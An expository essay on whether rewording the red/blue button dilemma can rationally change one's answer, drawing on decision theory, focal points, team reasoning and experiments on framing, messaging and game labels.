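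Another way to measure an option's complexity is to count its possible outcomes, as *Testing models of complexity aversion* (2025) does for lotteries. By this count, the individual wording gives red one outcome (you live) and blue two (you live or you die), so people who dislike complicated options should lean towards red. The collective wording also describes two outcomes, but they are outcomes of the whole vote rather than of either button, so a dislike of complexity gives readers no clear reason to prefer one button. If readers count other people's deaths as part of the outcome, red is no simpler than blue under either wording, because both buttons can lead to anything from no deaths to billions.

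## Whether a change of wording can rationally change the answer

In *Sawtooth Problems* (2026), an online essay from the weeks after Urban's poll, the writer gives two answers to the same table of outcomes. The writer confidently presses blue when the choice is between two buttons, but stays out of the blender in a variant of Roko's version that gives each person a blender instead. The variant leaves out children and anyone who is confused, so the toddlers who complicate other comparisons are not a factor. The writer finds this "hypocritical in an egregious kind of way".

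### The invariance argument

The argument against changing an answer when only the wording changes is that equivalent wordings describe the same problem, and one problem can't have two conflicting right answers. Anyone whose answer changes with the wording has therefore been wrong at least once. Tversky and Kahneman gave the name "invariance" to the requirement that equivalent wordings get the same answer. In 1986 they argued that no theory of how people ought to choose could do without it, even though people routinely violate it.

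The argument doesn't favour either button, but the inventor of the KILL and PEACE buttons rejected it.

The inventor's main opponent had collected ten variations on the pill poll for an online discussion. The collector thought that the first four, including the original, the individual wording and the blender, were the same in every way that matters. Some of the others change the outcomes. In one, shopkeepers are punished for refusing to display a ruling party's poster unless at least half refuse, so a successful refusal wins something new. The collector said that once someone sees that the first four are equivalent, it would be wrong to let labels sway the decision, because that would put feelings ahead of lives.

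The inventor replied that the table of outcomes shows what happens for each combination of choices, but not which combination will occur. That depends on the other people, who also read the labels. If most people will press a button marked PEACE, pressing it is safe. Trying to persuade them to switch to KILL is then dangerous, because if the campaign only partly succeeds, those who still press PEACE could die.

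The collector saw this as pandering to other people's mistakes, and thought the right response to people misled by a name was to educate them or keep them away from the buttons. The inventor pointed out that the mad scientist decides who takes part, and added that people who get a counterintuitive puzzle wrong are still worth saving. The collector answered that refusing to risk your life for people doesn't mean you think they are worthless.

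The collector and the inventor disagreed less than it seemed. The collector accepted that other people's ways of seeing a problem can be facts we have to deal with, but denied that this is a reason to adopt them. The inventor's reply doesn't require anyone to adopt them, just as keeping left in Britain and right in France doesn't require a driver to have confused beliefs about the two sides of the road.

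The reply excuses a change of answer only when the wording has changed what you expect others to do. Suppose you learn that everyone else read Urban's text and only your screen showed a blender. You should then expect the same blue share as in Urban's version, and if only expectations moved you, you would step in. If you still stay out, the wording has affected you directly. *Sawtooth Problems* seems to describe both effects. Its writer imagines learning that 58% of people stepped into their blenders, and the prospect of joining them next time still feels like a threat.

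### How far expectations have to move

A calculation posted soon after the 2023 pill poll shows when expectations should change the choice. Let v be the value you put on a stranger's life relative to your own. At v = 0 you care only about yourself, and at v = 1 you value a stranger's life as much as your own. At v = 0.1 you would give your life to save more than ten strangers, but not to save fewer.

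Suppose there are N other voters, where N is large. Your button makes a difference in two cases. If half of the others press blue, yours is the pivotal vote, the one that decides whether blue reaches its threshold. Pressing blue then saves about N/2 people, which is worth vN/2 to you. If fewer than half press blue, pressing it costs you your life, which is worth 1. Blue is therefore better when

P(your vote is pivotal) × vN/2 > P(blue falls short).

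Now describe your belief about the blue share by a density f, so that the probability of a share very close to x is f(x) times the width of the interval around it. With N voters, the possible shares are 1/N apart, so the chance that your vote is pivotal is about f(½)/N. Write F(½) for the probability that blue falls short. The N cancels out, and blue is better when

v > 2F(½) / f(½).

Group size drops out because a vote in a larger group is less likely to be pivotal but saves more people when it is. If you think every blue share is equally likely, f(½) is 1 and F(½) is ½, so v must exceed 1. This agrees with the earlier group of 101, where pressing blue added as many deaths as it prevented across all the cases.

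The table below assumes a normal (bell-shaped) belief with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Expected blue share | Chance that blue falls short | Strangers saved by your blue press, on average | v must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 1.21 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.99 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 84% | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 98% | 0.27 | 3.6 |

Suppose the button wording leads you to expect 60% of people to press blue, and the blender wording leads you to expect 30% to step in. If you value a stranger's life as much as your own, you should press blue and stay out of the blender. Your values are the same in both cases, and you have made no mistake.

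A smaller shift changes the answer for fewer people. If the expected share falls from 60% to 40%, only people whose v lies between 0.13 and 0.70 should switch, such as someone who would die to save three strangers but not two. People with a higher v should press blue both times, and people with a lower v should press red both times. Being more confident about the share widens this range, which runs from 0.04 to 1.8 when the standard deviation is 5 points.

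For people who care only about their own survival, the invariance argument holds without qualification, since nothing they could expect others to do makes blue better for them. Roko Mijic defends red on similar grounds, arguing that all-red is the only equilibrium that remains if everyone has a small chance of pressing the wrong button, because even a large blue majority could then fail by accident. His argument is correct for selfish players, but it leaves out the people whom a blue majority would save.

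Following the rule requires taking very small chances seriously. In a vote of 8 billion people with 60% expected for blue, a blue vote saves an average of 1.21 strangers because it has about a one in 3.3 billion chance of saving 4 billion people. Someone who thinks, as Kreuder does, that a pivotal vote is too unlikely to plan around will choose red under every wording.

The same odds weaken the argument about the colour-blind brother-in-law. In a worldwide vote, the chance that pressing blue saves any particular relative is also about one in 3.3 billion, while the chance that it kills you is 16%. You could still have reason to press blue out of love for your family, for example if you would rather die than outlive them, but your vote is very unlikely to save them.

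All the expected shares here are illustrative. Under the rule, a wording can change the best choice if it shifts expectations far enough, but experiments have to test whether real wordings do so.

### Labels as focal points

People can follow a label without being confused, although the charge of pandering rests on the assumption that they are. People who want nobody to die still have to settle on one of the two ways to achieve it, and the label may be the only clue they all share.

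*Focal Points* (Janssen, 1997), a survey of the theory, describes how well people can use such clues. When Schelling asked people to all write down the same positive whole number, two-fifths wrote 1. People who only had to write down a number chose many different ones. Picking the smallest number makes a match easier than picking a favourite, because many numbers could be a favourite and only one is the smallest.

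Mehta, Starmer and Sugden later tested this kind of coordination under controlled conditions. The chance that two randomly picked participants had named the same car manufacturer was 80%, compared with 79% for a mountain and 51% for a year. Participants who had no reason to match did so much less often, so people were not just giving the first answer that came to mind. Similarly, a reader who feels no attraction to the word PEACE may still press the button because others will expect people to press it.

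Schelling thought that if people follow a theory of rationality that requires them to ignore labels, they will coordinate less well than people who have never heard of it. He concluded that rational players should use any detail that helps them all. A reader of *Sawtooth Problems* suggested in a comment that the most honest framing effect would be an announcement, printed with the rules, that the focal point is red, or that it is blue. The announcement would not change any outcome in the table, but ignoring it would be foolish if everyone else had read it.

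Focal points are less secure when there are only two options, because singling out one also singles out the other. Janssen recounts an example by the philosopher David Gauthier, in which two people want to meet at one of two London stations, St Pancras or Marylebone. St Pancras stands out because one of them is coming from Leicester, and more trains from there go to St Pancras. Gauthier argued that each person can either seek the station that stands out or ignore the clue and pick at random. If both seek it, they are sure to meet, and otherwise they meet half the time, so both should seek it. Margaret Gilbert objected that they would be equally sure to meet if both avoided the obvious station and went to Marylebone.

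*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a unique focal point depends on strong assumptions about what each player finds salient. People who see a problem differently can still converge if they agree on which option stands out most, but readers of the two-button question often disagree about which one does.

### What people notice

The economist Michael Bacharach explained focal points by what people notice. In his theory, a person's frame is the set of features they have in mind when they choose. Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) describe players as rational within their frames, while "which game gets played" depends on non-rational factors such as perception.

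Janssen illustrates the theory with ten wooden blocks. Two players win a prize if they pick the same block. Two of the blocks are yellow and eight are red, and one of the red ones has a wavy grain that some people overlook. Players who notice only the colours should pick a yellow block, since two people who do this match half the time. Players who also notice the grain could pick the wavy block, but this is better only if the other player is more than 50% likely to have noticed the grain too.

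Under the collective wording, red's guarantee is a little like the wavy grain, in that people may miss it. A reader who has worked it out should ask how many others have. If most have not, a large blue vote is more likely, and joining it is less dangerous. Understanding the problem better than other people can therefore be a reason to choose as they do. The comparison is imperfect, because a player who picks the wavy block needs a match, while someone who presses red survives whatever the others do.

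People who haven't noticed a feature can't allow for others noticing it, which is a principle of the theory in Bacharach and Stahl's (1997) *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory*. For example, a player who hasn't noticed that some bottles have different shapes can't hold beliefs about who else has noticed. Similarly, a blue presser who has overlooked red's guarantee will not expect others to act on it, and may be too confident that blue will win.

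Bacharach and Stahl also doubted the theory's assumption that players settle on the equilibrium that is best for all of them, because experiments gave it little support. Their alternative begins with a player who does not think about the others and picks at random among the options as that player sees them. Suppose nine bottles are shaped like claret bottles and one like a hock bottle. A player who sees two kinds of bottle picks the hock bottle half the time, although it is only one of ten. A slightly more sophisticated player expects this and so has a good reason to always pick the hock bottle, even though the first player chose without any reasoning.

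### Asking what "we" should do

Players who respond to a focal point still ask what they should do given what others will probably do. A small group of economists and philosophers has studied people who instead begin by asking, "What should we do?" Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, call this team reasoning. A team reasoner works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does their part in it.

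The standard example is a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose "high" or "low". Each gets a large prize if both choose high, a small prize if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. Almost everyone chooses high, but ordinary game theory can't show that this is the rational choice. It implies only that a player should choose high if they expect the other to do so, and the same is true of low. A team reasoner chooses high because high-high is best for the pair.

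Caring more about the other player wouldn't solve this, since the players already want the same thing. Similarly, even someone with v = 1 can't use the decision rule without some expectation of what others will press.

Team reasoning does not necessarily favour blue. Gold and Sugden's basic version requires everyone to know that they all identify with the group and share its goal, and that one combination of actions is better than all the others. If the goal is for everyone to survive, all-red achieves it and so does every blue majority, so no single combination is best and the basic version does not determine what each person should choose.

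A variant that Bacharach called circumspect team reasoning does better, because it allows for people who do not think as a team. Each person belongs to the team with some known probability, and the members choose the best plan given how everyone else behaves. Suppose that in a large group, 10% of the people outside the team press blue and the rest press red. If half of the group belongs to the team and the whole team presses blue, blue gets 55% and nobody dies. If the team presses red, 5% of the group die. But if only 30% belong to the team and they press blue, blue gets 37% and all 37% die, compared with 7% if the team presses red. The team should press blue if it includes more than about 44% of the group.

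Wording could rationally change the answer by changing how many people think as "we". Bacharach believed that people don't choose whether this way of thinking comes to mind. When it does, they also get some sense of how likely it is to occur to others. He compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. Someone who sees the problem as one "for me" and someone who sees it as one "for us" can each be right about what to do.

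Bacharach also suggested that games tend to prompt the "we" frame if they have an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than an outcome they could reach together. The Stag Hunt has such an equilibrium, in which everyone hunts hare, but the two-button question does not, at least for people who care only about their own survival. If he was right, the outcomes of the two-button question alone give people little reason to think as a group, and words such as "everyone" might have more influence than they would in a Stag Hunt.

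In some versions of team reasoning, wording doesn't determine who "we" are. Gold and Sugden describe the philosopher Donald Regan's view that each person ought to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, for the good of all. On this view, the group to care about is always everyone. A change of wording can give a team member new evidence about how many others are cooperating, but everyone still ought to cooperate with them.

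### Preferences that depend on the description

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that rationality does not always require invariance. He is interested in people who know that two descriptions are equivalent and still value them differently. He doesn't defend the textbook framing effects, in which people usually revise their answers once someone shows them that the descriptions are equivalent.

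One of Bermúdez's examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. He prefers following the goddess's will to failing his people, and failing his people to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks such preferences can be rational because different descriptions bring out different reasons, and a complicated situation may call for attention to all of them.

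*Sawtooth Problems* fits this pattern well. It ranks standing by other people above playing safe, and playing safe above stepping into a blender, even though standing by other people and stepping into the blender lead to the same outcomes. Bermúdez's view explains how a thoughtful person can see that the two are equivalent and still be torn.

It is less helpful for deciding what to do. Someone who knows that both descriptions apply has the same reasons under either wording. If pressing blue protects other people, so does entering the blender, and if entering the blender is a needless risk, so is pressing blue. It is hard to see why the wording should determine which reasons matter more. Some of Bermúdez's critics make a related objection and ask whether people choose their frames rationally.

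Bermúdez gives an example of reasoning from one frame to another. Two drivers are stuck in a snowdrift, and each can dig or stay in the warm car. One of them would rather both dig than dig alone, partly because it is fairer. That driver may then notice that sitting in the car while the other digs is just as unfair, and begin to ask what the two of them should do together. A red presser who disliked the idea of being left to die could reason similarly about the people who press blue. A collective wording would then have changed the person's mind only by drawing attention to a value they already held.

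### Your own choice as evidence

The decision rule assumes that your beliefs about other people stay the same whichever button you press. Another calculation from the 2023 discussion drops this assumption. People think in similar ways, so if your reasoning leads you to blue, other people's probably does too, and your choice is evidence about theirs.

The person who made the calculation assumed very little about the share of people who would press blue, and represented this in a standard way, with a beta distribution whose parameters both equal ½. They then counted one's own choice as a single observation. The chance that blue falls short is then 0.18 if you press blue and 0.82 if you press red.

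On these figures, about 94% of the other people survive on average if you choose blue and 87.5% if you choose red. Your own chance is 82% with blue and 100% with red. Blue is better if the group is more than about 2.7 times as large as the number of strangers you would die to save. Someone who would die for 100 strangers should press blue in any group larger than about 270. Group size does not cancel out this time, because your choice is evidence about the whole group and its value does not depend on your vote being pivotal.

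The result surprised the person who calculated it. They had originally chosen red and doubted they would dare to accept an 18% chance of death because of a correlation. A reader objected that one answer can't justify such a large change of belief. It can here, but only because the calculation assumes that you know nothing else. If you had already seen 100 answers, split evenly, your own choice would move the chance that blue fails only to 0.46 or 0.54.

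The calculation's author agreed that a smaller change might be sensible, but maintained that blue would still be better in a large enough group, however weak the correlation. That isn't true for every starting belief. Suppose you expect about 30% to press blue, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and count your own choice as one more observation in the same way. The expected share of deaths is then about 30% if you choose blue and 27% if you choose red, because more support for blue means more deaths when blue is still likely to lose.

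Decision theorists also disagree about whether evidence of this kind is a reason to act. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the action that would be the best news about the world, so the correlation matters. Under causal decision theory, only what an action brings about matters, and pressing blue in secret doesn't make anyone else press it. Someone who accepts the causal view should use the rule with v, with the beliefs they held before choosing.

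The wording matters under both views. The calculation's author noted that a frightening blender should change people's starting belief about how many will choose blue. If it lowers the expected blue share to 30%, even people who treat their own choice as evidence of what others will do have good reason to stay out.

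## Experiments that describe the outcome for one person or for many

In questions about medicine and public health, researchers have tested changes similar to the move from individual to collective wording. Some experiments asked about either one patient or many. Others said that either the reader or other people would benefit. No participant's result depended on what other participants chose, so these experiments can show whether a description changes what people care about, but not whether it changes what they expect others to do.

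### One patient or many

In 1990 Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that physicians and students often decided differently about a single patient than about a group of similar patients. In one scenario, a treatment for a blood condition was risky but beneficial on average. Students who considered one woman with the condition were more likely to recommend the treatment than students who considered many such women.

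Each woman's prospects were the same in both versions, so a treatment that is right for one would seem to be right for all of them. The versions do differ in one way, which is that the total result for a large group is more predictable than the result for one person. If each person has an independent 60% chance of catching flu, a single patient either catches it or doesn't, but a group of 1,000 will almost always have between 550 and 650 cases.

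People treat repeated bets differently from single ones when money is at stake. The economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but would have accepted 100 such bets. The chance of losing money overall on the 100 bets is less than one in 2,000. By the same reasoning, a risky treatment should look better for a group than for one patient, but Redelmeier and Tversky found the opposite.

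DeKay, Nickerson and colleagues gave the blood-condition scenario to 1,013 prospective jurors and found little support for the 1990 result (*Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, 2000). The 1990 study had described the risks as probabilities for the individual and as frequencies for the group, so its two versions differed in more than the number of patients. DeKay and colleagues varied these features separately, along with the wording of the possible answers. None of these changes significantly affected how strongly people recommended the treatment. When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, people who saw the revised answer wording recommended the treatment more often for the group than for the individual. DeKay and colleagues concluded that the reported differences between decisions for individuals and for groups "are not robust".

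Some of the same researchers later asked 168 doctors, medical students and undergraduates to rank nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), either for one patient or for 1,000. When the cards gave percentages, the average rank of no vaccine was 8.40 for one patient and 7.54 for 1,000. When the cards gave numbers of people, the average ranks were 8.39 and 8.79. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the experiment had a 78% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one from 1990.

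The undergraduates expected a bigger difference than the rankings showed. Of those who answered a follow-up question, 73% thought that the option of not vaccinating would look better or worse to them if they considered 1,000 patients instead of one, or the reverse. Those who had considered one patient tended to think that vaccination would look better for 1,000. This is a reason to be cautious about confident predictions that wording the button question in individual terms would greatly increase the red vote.

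The researchers favor the explanation that people add up money across bets but do not offset one patient's harm against another's benefit, so someone deciding for 1,000 patients works out what is best for one and applies it to all. A voter who uses the same shortcut in the button question presses red, even under a collective wording, because red is the safest button for any one voter. But the shortcut works for the patients only because one patient's treatment does not affect another's health, while each blue vote can affect whether other blue pressers live.

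### Messages about yourself or other people

A message can also name a different beneficiary. Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, put signs above 66 soap and hand-gel dispensers in an American hospital. Some signs read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases", and others had "patients" in place of "you". A control sign written by the hospital's managers read "Gel in, wash out". A team that did not know the hypothesis weighed the dispenser bags to measure use in the two weeks before the signs went up and the two weeks after. Use rose by almost half at the dispensers with the patient sign and changed little at the others.

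Someone could have read the sign at one dispenser and used another, so Grant and Hofmann ran a second experiment nine months later. They put the "you" sign in four hospital units and the "patients" sign in four similar ones. Trained observers covertly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after contact with patients. Hand cleaning rose from 81% to 89% of occasions in the units with the "patients" sign and stayed at 80% in the units with the "you" sign.

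The second experiment is weaker evidence than the dispenser experiment, in which the difference between the signs' effects was significant. In the second experiment, the rise was significant in one set of units and there was no significant change in the other, but the 8.8-point difference between the two changes is only about 1.2 times its standard error. That standard error may be too small, because the calculation treats all 567 observations as independent when several may come from the same nurse or doctor. Both experiments ended two weeks after the signs went up, so the effect may have faded later.

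Grant and Hofmann think the patient sign worked because health workers feel protected from disease but know that patients are vulnerable. If so, the effect came from who was at risk, not from how many people were. The signs differed in both, since "you" is one person and "patients" are a group. They suspected that "a patient" might have worked even better than "patients", because people are more likely to help one person than several.

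In *Don't get it or don't spread it*, Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021) tested a similar change on Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read a text and a flier that presented the virus as a serious threat "to you", "to your community" or to both. They then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to take precautions such as washing their hands more often and staying at home.

The table shows the change under each wording, in percentage points for the hospital experiments and in points on the 100-point scale for the pandemic ones.

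| Experiment | Compared with | Change when the message names "you" | Change when it names others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital dispensers, soap or gel used | Before the signs | −1.5 | +16.9 |
| Hospital units, hands cleaned | Before the signs | −0.3 | +8.5 |
| COVID-19 precautions, 14 March 2020 | People who saw no message | +2.8 | +5.5 |
| COVID-19 precautions, 17–30 April 2020 | The same people before the message | +3.6 | +3.3 |

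Jordan and colleagues repeated the March comparison two days later. Among the 1,930 people who saw a message in either study, the community message did about two and a half points better than the personal one. By late April the advantage had gone. Among 3,985 people, the community message did 0.1 points worse after adjustment for earlier answers, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so an advantage as large as the one in March is very unlikely. Between March and late April, confirmed American cases had risen from under 2,000 to more than 500,000, and the researchers had changed the text and the list of precautions. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people may have come to think about the virus differently, but their data can't show why the effect disappeared.

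A replication in Japan found no advantage either. *Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention* (Miyajima and Murakami, 2021) tested 1,583 people in late May 2020. The community message and the personal message increased people's intentions to help prevent COVID-19 by about the same amount, even though researchers usually describe Japan as a more collectivist culture than the United States. Participants had to identify the message they had seen before they could continue, so inattention is unlikely to explain the result. In a second study with 1,686 people, a message about the reader's family also did about as well as the others.

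Jordan and colleagues measured behaviour as well as intentions in a test with the 152,556 subscribers to a pandemic newsletter. Of the people who opened the email, 6.3% clicked a link to a contact-tracing app when the message described a benefit to themselves, 6.6% when it described a benefit to others and 7.3% when it described both. But the publisher divided subscribers by surname and sent each group its message on a different day, so the wording may not have caused the differences.

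Jordan and colleagues also describe later experiments by other researchers. Banker and Park tested Facebook advertisements and found that "protect yourself" and "protect your loved ones" did equally well, while "protect your community" attracted fewer clicks than "protect yourself". Falco and Zaccagni sent text messages to people in Denmark, and only those about the reader or the reader's family made people more willing to stay at home. How close the reader feels to the people in the message may therefore matter more than whether it mentions one person or many. In the button question, "everyone" includes the reader's family, but it does not bring them to mind as directly as "your loved ones" would.

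The two messages in each of these pairs differ in meaning. Washing your hands could protect you without protecting patients, or the reverse, so neither hospital sign implies the other. Jordan and colleagues' personal text warns about catching the virus, while their community text warns about spreading it. Some messages also make a moral appeal. The Japanese community message told readers to do their part, while the personal message told them to do what they could to keep themselves safe. A reader who responds more strongly to one message may have learned or remembered another reason to act. The individual and collective wordings of the button question, by contrast, contain the same reasons.

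### Explaining herd immunity

Research on herd immunity also openly gives people new information. If enough people are vaccinated, a disease can no longer spread easily, which also protects those who are not. Betsch, Böhm and colleagues (2017), in *On the benefits of explaining herd immunity in vaccine advocacy*, tested whether knowing this makes people more willing to get vaccinated. Their experiment included an interactive simulation in which an infection spread through a population with few vaccinated people and died out in one with many.

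The participants were 2,107 adults in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, India, Hong Kong, Vietnam and South Korea. *Social nudges for vaccination* notes that they were not a representative sample. People in cultures that focus on collective benefits were generally more willing to get vaccinated to begin with. The explanation increased willingness overall, with the largest increase in cultures without that focus.

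The same explanation can also give people a reason not to get vaccinated, because it tells them that other people's vaccinations protect them, just as theirs protects others. *Inviting free-riders or appealing to prosocial behavior* (2013) points out that the incentive to rely on others grows as more people are vaccinated, because vaccination still has costs and risks. By contrast, once a majority presses blue, another blue vote is unnecessary but carries no risk, so a person who expects a blue majority has no selfish reason to avoid blue.

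The comparison participants did not receive the explanation, so the experiment tests the effect of learning a fact about the group. This is still relevant to the button question, because telling people who read an individual wording that a blue majority also protects those who pressed blue by mistake would be similar to explaining herd immunity. A reader who then switched to blue would do so because of the new insight rather than a preference for collective language.

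### Lives saved or lives lost

Wording can also present the same outcome as a gain or a loss. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, Peng, He and colleagues (2013) gave 420 medical students a positive, neutral or negative description and asked them to choose between surgery and radiotherapy, either for themselves or as advice to patients. The students chose surgery more often after a positive or neutral description than after a negative one, and they chose radiotherapy more often for themselves than for patients.

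The best-known test of gain and loss wording is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Readers choose between two responses to a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. Half see both options described by the number of lives saved, and the other half by the number of deaths.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved. | There is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be. |
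| Deaths | 400 people will die. | There is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will. |

If the sure option leaves exactly 200 people alive, the two rows describe the same choice. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. In the original experiment, 72% of people chose the sure option when the text described lives saved, but only 22% did when it described deaths.

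This reversal has held up much better than the difference between one patient and many. Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Online Laboratory*, found it again among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, included the problem in a survey of 2,058 Americans, who answered on a six-point scale from preferring the sure option to preferring the gamble. The average was 2.85 when the text was about lives saved and 3.84 when it was about deaths.

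The two averages fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, 3.5, but neither is far from it. The effect appeared again when the same people answered again a few weeks later. Each person saw the same version both times, so the survey does not show how many would have contradicted themselves after seeing both versions.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe, writing on The Experimental Philosophy Blog in 2025, contrasted this record with research on priming. Psychologists had reported that incidental details, such as sitting at a dirty desk, could change people's moral judgments, but many of those findings failed to replicate. Knobe argues that framing effects do not show that judgments are unstable. When he reads the disease problem, the sure option seems right to him in one version, the gamble seems right in the other, and it also seems clear that both versions must have the same answer. He has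 all three intuitions at once, even though they contradict one another. *Sawtooth Problems* reports a similar conflict between intuitions about the button and the blender.

Both versions of the disease problem describe the same 600 people, so it provides no evidence about individual versus collective wording. It is more relevant to the choice between "survive" and "die" in a button question. Mentioning deaths makes people more willing to gamble in the disease problem, so it might also make them more willing to press blue. The online polls provide weak evidence for this.

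The comparison is only approximate, though, because the disease gamble could save three times as many people as the sure option, while blue offers the chooser nothing better than red does. Someone who becomes more willing to take risks for a better outcome still has no selfish reason to press blue.

### Whether the options are fully described

Some critics deny that the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. Readers of the first version learn that the sure option will save 200 people, but not what happens to the other 400. Readers of the second learn that 400 people will die under the sure option, but not what happens to the other 200. In both versions, each outcome of the gamble accounts for all 600 people.

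Suppose a reader takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and expects 100 of the others to recover anyway. The sure option then saves 300 people, more than the gamble's average of 200. If the same reader takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, and expects 100 of the others to die too, the sure option saves only 100 people, so the gamble is better. This reader can choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second without being inconsistent, because they have understood the two versions as describing different outcomes.

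A complete description would say that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not be saved, or that 400 people will die and 200 will not die. It could still emphasise gains or losses, but readers would no longer have to guess what happens to the rest. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, replicated and extended an earlier experiment by DeKay and Dou and found that the effect remains when the descriptions are complete and matched in form across options. Missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may be part of it, since an effect can persist and still be smaller.

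The two versions of the disease problem are equivalent when their descriptions are complete, because each follows from the other. The messages about hand-washing and COVID-19 and the explanation of herd immunity don't have this equivalence.

Leaving out an outcome can also affect tests of the button question. Wang and Zhang's collective text states the good outcome of the threshold option, but their other text does not, and this may explain part of any difference in answers.

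A cleaner comparison would state every outcome in both versions. The individual version could read: "If you press red, you live. If you press blue, you live if more than half press blue, and otherwise you die." The collective version could read: "If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, everyone who pressed red lives and everyone who pressed blue dies." The order of the clauses would still differ.

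## Experiments with labels and wording in cooperation and coordination games

Economists and psychologists run laboratory games in which each player's payoff depends on what the other players choose, as survival does in the two-button question. They have run the same game under different names, or described the same choice as giving in one version and taking in another. Such changes could affect how much players care about each other or what they expect each other to do.

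### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

In the best-known experiment, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (*The Name of the Game*, 2004) had 48 male college students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They called it the "Wall Street Game" for some students and the "Community Game" for others. Cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher in the Community Game. Other students had picked the players for their reputations as likely or unlikely cooperators, but these reputations didn't predict who cooperated.

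The researchers repeated the experiment with 40 Israeli trainee pilots, using the names Bursa (stock exchange) Game and Kommuna Game, and again found more cooperation under the community name. The trainees expected more cooperation from each other in the Kommuna Game, but their flight instructors expected no such difference. A separate group of students who only predicted the results also underestimated the name's effect. In the flu vaccine study, undergraduates instead overestimated the effect of a change of description. People who confidently predict how a rewording would change the button vote could likewise overestimate or underestimate its effect.

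In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates always earns less than they would have by defecting, even if the other player cooperates too, while someone who presses blue in the two-button question loses nothing if blue wins. But a blue presser who guesses wrong dies, whereas a cooperator who guesses wrong loses only a little money. The prisoner's dilemma also lasted seven rounds, so even a selfish player may cooperate early on to keep the other player cooperating. That reason doesn't apply to the two-button question, which people answer only once.

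Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and Munkhammar (2012) had students in Stockholm play a game only once, for money. Each player earned 50 kronor if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player earned 5 kronor and the other earned 80. The instructions called the options A and B, and only the name of the game varied. In the "Stock Market Game", 26.4% of players cooperated, compared with 44.9% in the "Community Game".

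Other researchers have had less success. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) collects earlier results and adds an experiment with students in Zurich. The table lists the comparisons between a community name and a financial one for which figures are available, including those by Columbus and colleagues, Brandts and Schwieren, and De Haan and Van Veldhuizen.

| Experiment | People | Rounds | Advantage of the community name, in percentage points |
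|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues, 2004 | 48 | 7 | +34.6 |
| Mollerstrom and colleagues, 2012 | 448, about half of them in this comparison | 1 | +18.5 |
| Columbus and colleagues, 2020 | 204 | 1 | +10.7 |
| Brandts and Schwieren, 2009 | 93 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Zurich students, 2023 | 96 | 1 | −1.5 |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen, 2015 | 52 | 1 | −8.9 |

The highest and lowest figures both come from samples of about 50 people. With 52 people split evenly, a one-shot comparison has a margin of error of about 27 points, so the −8.9 figure is not evidence that the effect reverses. The table suggests that a community name often increases cooperation, but probably by less than the famous experiment found. It is also unclear which name causes the difference, because most studies that compared a label with a neutral description found no significant difference.

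Differences between people don't explain the pattern either. *Gender differences in social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2013) found that women responded strongly to the name of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and men did not, but the largest effect in the table comes from an all-male group.

### Whether names change values or expectations

Expectations make no difference to a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma, but they matter to players who dislike taking advantage of someone who cooperates. Suppose that a player in the Stockholm game minds being ahead, and that each krona of the lead takes away 0.6 kronor's worth of satisfaction. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 80 kronor and a lead of 75, which is worth 80 − 45 = 35. Cooperating would have brought 50. Against a defector, cooperating still brings only 5 and defecting brings 20. If p is the chance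 that the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when

50p + 5(1 − p) > 35p + 20(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > ½.

For two players like this, the game has become a Stag Hunt. If the word "Community" raises p from 40% to 60%, they should switch from defecting to cooperating, even though they care about each other no more than before. The rule with v allows the same kind of change in the two-button question.

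Mollerstrom and colleagues tested whether names work this way. In one version of their experiment, only one player in each pair chose. A computer chose for the partner, who knew nothing about the game. The computer cooperated as often as real players had under the same name. The effect of the name almost disappeared, with 26.8% of players cooperating in the Stock Market Game and 28.7% in the Community Game.

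That result is hard to interpret. If the word "Community" makes people more generous, players should have cooperated more in the Community Game here too. They should also have done so if people cooperate because they expect cooperation, since the computer cooperated more in that game. People may be generous only to partners who they think would be generous in return, and they can't learn anything about a person from a move the computer makes for them. Or the players, who knew the computer's procedure but not its actual rates of cooperation, may never have worked out that the game's name affected those rates.

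The researchers had first suspected that players cooperated to look good, so they repeated the one-sided game with 137 choosers and let the passive partner see the game and the choice. The name still had no significant effect.

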